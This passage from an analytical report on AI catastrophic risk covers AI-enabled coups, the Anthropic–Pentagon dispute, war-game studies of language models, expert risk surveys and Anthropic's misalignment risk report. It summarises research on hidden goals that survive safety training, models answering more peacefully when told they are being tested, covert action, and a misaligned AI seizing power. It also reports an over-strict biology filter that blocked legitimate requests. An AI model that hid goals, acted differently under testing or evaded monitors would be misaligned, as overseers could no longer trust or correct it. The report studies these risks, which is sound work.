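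But real soldiers watch one another. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when its leaders convince the rest of the army that it has already won. On this view, replacing a few units could matter much more than the simple model implies if it made the plotters look unbeatable, but hardly at all if everyone still expected them to lose. Controlling communications would also matter, as would AI-made videos of generals announcing their support.

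History is much less helpful for estimating a probability. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, or more than seven a year, and about half succeeded. But most took place in poorer countries with weak institutions, and none of the plotters had advanced AI. The historical rate of successful coups in rich, long-established democracies is close to zero, so multiplying it by some factor for AI gives a very low probability even if AI makes a new kind of coup possible. Murray and colleagues had the same problem with cyberattacks that nobody makes today.

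AI systems cannot yet occupy a parliament. Armies and police forces still consist mainly of people, and building enough robots to replace them would take years, which is a good reason to doubt that such a coup is close. But a plotter might not need to replace everyone, because AI surveillance could help a small loyal force find and arrest the organisers of a strike before it began.

Another objection is that companies train models to refuse such requests and that testers would discover a hidden loyalty. The evidence on detection is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour planted in a model could survive safety training. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A defence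 ministry that buys a finished model is usually closer to the fourth team's position, and insiders who had planted the loyalty would want to keep it there.

Competition between companies is better protection, at least for now. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reached similar levels on AISI's hacking tests within a short time of each other, so neither company had a lasting monopoly on hacking ability. A monopoly becomes more likely if automated research lets a leading company pull further ahead with each generation of models.

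People who used AI to seize power would also have to trust it. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because they could no longer use other people to keep it in check. This risk ought to deter cautious plotters, but it adds to the danger for everyone else, because a reckless plotter's attempt could end with either the plotter or the AI in power.

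The argument is best supported on the importance of human cooperation, for which there is a century of cases, and least supported on when AI could replace that cooperation. The evidence is enough to count seizure of power among the possible routes to catastrophe, but not to rank it against biological weapons work.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons reached the American courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court's account of the events. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario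 Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused.

Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, and that using it this way would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up. Agencies can lawfully buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI could combine into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent this kind of surveillance.

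The department wanted the law, not a supplier, to set the limits. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the disagreement was mainly about who should have the final say. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supported the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a model that is critical to a mission. A commander who plans an operation with Claude needs to know that it will not refuse halfway through.

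Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though he could have let the contracts lapse and bought another company's model. The label lets the government exclude companies whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment described the statute he used as rarely invoked. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days, and barred its contractors from subcontracting to Anthropic.

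Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also argued that the department was contradicting itself by calling the product a risk while wanting Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law-firm summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers in the California case said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, a narrower effect than Hegseth's announcement had suggested.

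Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that Hegseth made two designations under different laws, which is why there are two cases. The courts have reached opposite results so far.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
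| Main ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld it by two votes to one |
| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026; see also Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Washington judges were more reluctant to overrule the military. In April they weighed one company's financial loss against the prospect of a court managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

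At the hearing in May, two of the three judges emphasised that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. This is close to the worry that a model has hidden loyalties, in this case to its supplier. The court accepted the government's fear of a model that a company still partly controlled, whereas Anthropic had feared that a government with full control of a model would misuse it.

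Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

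A supplier's terms are a weak control, whoever wins the dispute. A government with several suppliers can choose one with fewer conditions, and Anthropic's restriction on surveillance protected only Americans. The dispute provides little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because neither side has shown that the department used Claude for the two prohibited purposes.

### Language models in war games

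Researchers can simulate the decisions that governments might use AI for. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries that could trade, negotiate, arm or attack. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

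Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, so it played 14 of the 42 sides.

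| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

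Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, in which the game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini's single all-out war was deliberate. Because the table counts where each side ended up, including by accident, it may overstate how far the models chose to go.

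Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Its win rate against other models rose from 0% to 75%. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have thought it the most restrained of the three models. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

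### Are simulated leaders like real ones?

Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so a rate of 95% is better evidence about the game than about any future crisis. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial, with fictional states and fixed conditions for victory. Some instructions also encouraged the models to act boldly. The rising power in one scenario was told that its opportunity might not come again, and the game described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Gemini may partly have been playing its assigned role when it wrote that its unpredictability was a tool.

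But artificiality cannot explain everything, because war games with human players are artificial too. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and officers who took part were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also suggests that people may be less restrained than they seem from the historical record, which contains no great-power crisis that ended in nuclear use.

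A much larger study found far less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 9,514 multiple-choice questions five times each, for about 380,000 answers. In crisis questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The share of answers that recommended either a threat or actual use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

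Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Jensen and colleagues counted answers, while Payne counted games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides. The highest rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found was 1.9%. If each decision in Payne's games independently had that chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.981³¹). The rest of the gap probably comes from the longer contest, in which each side reacts to the other's last move, and from the way Payne's scenarios reward winning.

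The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real differences in strategy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

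A model's reassuring answer may depend on being told that it is in a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and the rating fell for all 20 models. The models also gave less weight to the chance of victory. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive, but a defence ministry that announced the purpose of its safety test would get more peaceful advice during the test than in a crisis.

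These studies support fairly well the narrow conclusion that a leader should not treat one model's answer as a stable judgement about a crisis. They give much less support to any forecast of how often AI advice would cause a war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and none of these studies measured whether a model's advice changes what a real decision-maker does.

### AI in nuclear command

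Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having such weapons, and North Korea. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle for the United States and China.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 shows why a person's judgement can matter. A satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a malfunction.

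A pledge about the final decision would still let AI interpret the satellite data, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the list of options. A president with ten minutes to decide would formally be in control, but might have no practical way to question the AI's summary. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. People were supervising the batteries both times, but software did much of the work of identifying threats.

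Better warning technology can increase the risk that officers accept a false alarm as real if it makes them too trusting. Suppose a warning system produces a serious false alarm once every ten years, and officers accept one in 100 of them. The chance of an accepted false alarm is then 1 in 1,000 a year. If AI halved the number of false alarms, but officers trusted it so much that they accepted one in 20, the chance would rise to 1 in 400.

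Governments also have a reason to weaken their pledges. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible, because the leader has less freedom to back down. A state that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might find this attractive. Other states would then have to worry about faults in its software as well as its government's intentions.

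### Would limits leave a state weaker than its rivals?

Supporters of wide military use argue that a country which restrains itself will lose to one that doesn't. If an enemy's AI can find targets in seconds, an army that waits for a person to approve each shot may be destroyed before it fires. The war in Ukraine partly supports this argument. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have developed drones that can complete an attack without the pilot. A democracy that refused such weapons could be easier to invade, and conquest by a dictatorship would also be a catastrophe for the democracy's citizens.

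The argument is much weaker for domestic surveillance. Watching foreign armies helps a country defend itself, but a file on every citizen adds little to its defences and is what a leader would need to stop a strike or find an informant. A court can authorise surveillance of particular suspects, so a government can pursue foreign spies without giving an agency everyone's data.

Restraint in nuclear command can make a state safer even if its rivals do not reciprocate, because a state that launched by mistake would face retaliation. An unreliable weapon also gives no advantage, since an army whose autonomous drone attacks its own troops is weaker than it would have been with a slower, piloted drone. This argument for restraint therefore applies to autonomous weapons only to the extent that they are unreliable, and it will weaken as they improve.

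Agreements between rivals could reduce the pressure, but compliance is hard to verify for autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and bombers. A drone that needs a pilot's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can remove the approval requirement with a software update.

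## Expert surveys, forecasts and outside reviews

When researchers can't estimate a probability from past cases, they can ask experts for estimates. Saeri and colleagues did this for 24 AI risks in a study published in June 2026. Their panel gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks about a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, partly because their questions concerned much larger catastrophes. Other experts have closely examined a single danger, such as a man-made epidemic or a misaligned model inside an AI company.

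### How the survey worked

The survey used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A panel answers the same questions several times and can revise its answers after each round, when the organisers share the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, without names. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Repeating the questions also clears up disagreements that arose only because people read a definition differently.

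Saeri and colleagues ran three survey rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they had declared expertise in it, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

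For example, an expert might put 5 points on negligible, 15 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. The last figure is that expert's probability of a catastrophe, which here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, the weighted average severity is 3.45.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

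### The panel's estimates

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
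| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread without anyone intending it. Deliberate disinformation is a separate risk.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Mitigations lowered the figure for every risk, but none fell below 5%. Five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The figure for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%.

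The panel gave misalignment a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than for false information. Misalignment still missed the top five because the ranking used mean severity, which also counts lesser harms, and the panel expected more of those from false information. A regulator concerned only with catastrophes would therefore rank misalignment above false information, while one concerned with all harm might rank it below.

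### How firm is the order?

The top four risks are too close to rank. Their mean severities differ by at most 0.02, and an expert who moved two percentage points from "severe" to "catastrophic" would change a score by that much. Their probabilities differ more, but the intervals overlap widely. If dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics had the same average among experts of this kind, a gap as large as the one in the table would still appear in about one survey in six.

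False information probably ranks below dangerous capabilities. Their intervals overlap slightly, but a gap of 8.7 points would arise by chance in about one survey in 100. Both calculations treat the two groups of raters as independent, although some people belonged to both.

The intervals show roughly where the panel's average might have fallen with a different sample of similar experts. The true probability of a catastrophe could lie far outside them. An average can also hide disagreement. If seven of ten experts said 5% and three said 60%, the average would be 21.5%, the same as if all ten had said 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level.

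The order changed when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, whatever their field:

| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Competitive dynamics dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th by severity. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of the lists, and even the most popular choice appeared only about twice that often. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both measures, which is stronger evidence of their importance than any single rank in either list.

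### Adding up the probabilities

The probabilities of the 18 risks that reached 10% add up to at least 180%, so the sum can't be the chance that at least one of them occurs. The categories overlap, and one disaster could easily belong to several. For example, if two companies raced to release a model that can design pathogens, and a terrorist used it to start a pandemic, that event would count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

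The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If every catastrophe also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%, the same as for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

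### The panel and the questions

People who spend their careers on a danger may overestimate it, or may have chosen their careers because they were already worried. Some panellists had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and those who were more worried may have been more likely to reply. If every group of specialists exaggerated its own risk equally, the percentages would be too high but the ranking of risks would not change. If experts on weapons exaggerate more than experts on unemployment, the ranking could be wrong too.

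The panel is also less independent of other research than its size suggests. The study's co-authors, many of whom were panellists, include Chin, Jackson, Murray and Ziosi, who have led work on modelling or managing AI risk, and Casper, who led the Harvard pre-mortem on terrorism. When the survey's findings match one of their papers, both may partly reflect the views of the same people. Showing panellists one another's reasons helps to correct mistakes, but it can also reinforce an assumption that they all share.

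The wording matters most for financial losses. In a pilot, the organisers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even the new threshold may be low for cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues used an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, or $2.5 trillion over five years, so AI would need to account for only 4% of that to cause $100 billion in losses. An expert who added up the losses from many attacks could reasonably have given a probability close to 100%, while one who pictured a single enormous attack could have given 5%.

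The organisers kept the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario vague because they feared that a specific budget would influence the answers. One expert may have imagined better chatbot filters, while another imagined a treaty with inspections. The drop from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore can't be credited to any particular control.

Despite these problems, the survey provides estimates where trials and capability tests provide none, as with power centralisation. Panellists also explained their answers. One argued that power centralisation would persist because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that it would be hard to reverse this with technical fixes alone. Other researchers can examine that argument even if they distrust the 18% figure.

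### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics, how likely various disasters were. The superforecasters' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, and the AI experts' was 0.35%.

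These figures are at least 60 times lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in the Delphi study, but the tournament defined catastrophe far more strictly. It required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required either one million deaths or a set level of financial losses. The tournament figures are also medians, which a few very high estimates barely affect, whereas the Delphi figures are averages. And the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

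When AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question about the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, the experts' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. This suggests that superforecasters would probably have given lower percentages than the Delphi panel did.

But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and they have underestimated AI progress. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One question proves little about either group, and skill at forecasting mathematics results may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Still, this result weakens the case for always preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates.

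More discussion may not settle the disagreement. In a later project, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of debate and shared reading. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much, so they probably disagreed more about how to interpret the facts than about the facts themselves.

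### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute published a narrower study in July 2025, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants gave a baseline estimate, an estimate for a world in which AI had reached a certain ability, and an estimate for that world with safeguards added. The experts' median answers were:

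| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The five-year figures are based on the assumption that the yearly chance stays constant. The safeguards were mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, together with measures to keep models proprietary and hard to jailbreak.

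Unlike the Delphi study, this design produces an estimate of marginal risk. AI raises the estimated annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The experts thought the safeguards would remove 1.1 of those 1.2 points. If the estimates are roughly right, this is a strong argument for the safeguards, but it applies to the whole package. Some developers publish their models' weights, so a government that introduced only DNA screening shouldn't expect the full reduction.

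Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after they gave their answers. Taken literally, this means that the 1.5% estimate already applies. However, the experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be very useful in a laboratory. Active Site's trial that summer casts doubt on that assumption, because o3 and other leading models gave beginners no measurable advantage on the central tasks. The early pass is therefore some reason for more concern, but also some reason to think that the test was a poor proxy for real help.

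The number of attempts is another weak point in these forecasts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October statement by Dario Amodei that Anthropic had detected and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Amodei also mentioned worrying results in uplift trials. Forecasters could use this information to revise their estimates only if they knew how many attempts there were and how competent the people behind them seemed.

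### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Experts can also assess one workplace in detail. Anthropic does this for its own models to judge how likely a misaligned one is to cause or contribute to a catastrophe. In its first such assessment, a trial run in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible" (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

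In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The assessment covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are probably not very good at acting covertly. Another is that hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, given experience with earlier models, the training methods and the results of alignment tests. A third is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model had known faults or misbehaved only in certain situations. Anthropic called its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against hidden misalignment that affected everything a model did.

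Several layers of protection can make the combined risk small. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, a 10% chance that such a model can act covertly, and a 40% chance that the safeguards then fail. The chance of all three is 0.2%. But a misaligned model that recognises tests might both pass the alignment tests and hide its ability to act covertly. If that raised the chance of covert ability to 50%, the combined chance would be 1%. Anthropic lists unexpectedly common test recognition among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

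The assessment also covers problems in Anthropic's own procedures, several of which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. In another, training put pressure on the reasoning that models write before they answer. A model rewarded for reassuring reasoning may learn to produce it regardless of what it then does, which makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. This may catch mistakes, but it adds little reassurance about misalignment, because a misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve the assessment.

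Words such as "low" are difficult to compare with the percentages in a survey. In 1951 American intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility", and Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The change from "very low" to "low" suggests that Anthropic had become less confident, but it is weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe was.

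### METR's reviews

In October METR published an outside review of the misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

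The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating itself. The rating rests mainly on the models' limited ability to act covertly, so each new model that is better at this weakens the case for it. If Anthropic had shown that its models were aligned or that its safeguards could contain them, more of the argument might also apply to the next model.

The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even this limited access was useful, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

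METR (2026) also found in May that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its February conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. In November, with much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is supposed to trigger a response before the danger becomes high.

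Readers can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep competitors from getting information that could speed up their work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

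Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Publishing details of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. A regulator could avoid much of that risk by requiring companies to show the full evidence to several independent reviewers in confidence, and publishing where the reviewers disagreed.

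## When a high risk ranking justifies control

Even if experts agreed on which AI-assisted activity was the most dangerous, a government would still have to decide whether to restrict it. The controls might barely reduce the danger, or they might block so much useful work that they did more harm than good. The American government faced this decision in late 2026, after AI companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects messages, payments and passwords online.

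### A cost-benefit test

A control is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes by blocking useful work:

*net benefit = expected harm × share of that harm the control prevents − benefits the control blocks*

In the invented example, weapons biology (activity A) causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, and fraud and manipulation (activity C) cause 200. A control that cuts A's deaths by 10% saves 1,000 lives a year, while one that halves C's deaths saves 100. The control on A prevents a much smaller share of deaths but saves ten times as many lives, because A causes 50 times as many expected deaths as C.

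The harm that controls cause can reverse this order. If the control on A also delays vaccines, and the delays cause 1,200 deaths a year, it does more harm than good. If the control on C causes only 20 deaths a year, it still saves 80 lives on balance, so a regulator should prefer it even though C is less dangerous. The probability of A is also disputed. If it is 1 in a million a year instead of 1 in 1,000, the control on A would save only one life a year, and almost any harm it caused would outweigh that.

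Controls can also overlap. If firms that make DNA to order already stop half the attacks that an AI filter would stop, adding the filter prevents only half as much harm as it would alone.

Officials may find the harm from attacks easier to see than the harm from controls. An attack that a control failed to stop has victims and leads to an inquiry. When a filter delays a vaccine, nobody can name the people an earlier vaccine would have saved.

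### What restrictions cost honest users

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes this conflict as a "use-misuse tradeoff". Removing a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also deprives students and scientists of help with studying and fighting diseases.

When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August, it in effect accepted that Fable 5 could safely answer about 85% of the requests the filter had been diverting. For about two months, then, many biologists had received worse answers than necessary. The original filter may still have been a reasonable choice, because a company can relax a strict filter later but cannot take back dangerous help.

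Security specialists can lose even more, because Astra's ordinary safeguards stop nearly all requests for a working demonstration of a software flaw. OpenAI's programme for approved defenders allows most of these requests, so verified access can restore much of the benefit that a filter blocks. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the aim as reducing friction for defenders, but approved users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

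OpenAI has also paid to bring defenders into its schemes. It offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September 2026, committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Part of that sum is a discount on OpenAI's own products. Later that month, OpenAI offered access to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and the energy sector. These figures indicate effort and need, but they don't measure how many attacks the schemes have prevented.

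Companies disagree about how many defenders to admit. Anthropic at first limited the unrestricted version of Mythos 5 to a small vetted group. OpenAI considers it a mistake to restrict such models to a few approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, and wants to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. Wider access suits OpenAI commercially, but the argument has merit, since a water company or a small hospital needs to find its security flaws as much as a large bank does. But more accounts also give thieves more to steal. If criminals hijacked one approved account in 10,000 each year, 100 accounts would lead to one hijacking a century on average, and 50,000 accounts would lead to five a year.

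The harm that restrictions prevent is harder to measure than their drawbacks. A would-be attacker who meets a refusal may give up, reword the request or switch to another company's model, and the first company sees only the refusal. The evidence is mixed. Most novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study showed no sign of difficulty with 2025 safeguards, while the outsiders Anthropic paid to attack Fable 5's filters found no universal jailbreak. But an attacker needs only one capable model that will answer, so even the strictest filter achieves little if a rival company's is weak.

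### When anyone can download the model

Filters and identity checks do not restrict anyone who has a copy of a model's weights. Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards trained into the model itself, and that some developers publish weights without safeguards. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did in 2023, a week after Meta gave researchers access on request.

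Falling costs also increase the number of developers a government would have to supervise. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did by 2024. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, which many criminal groups and very small states could afford.

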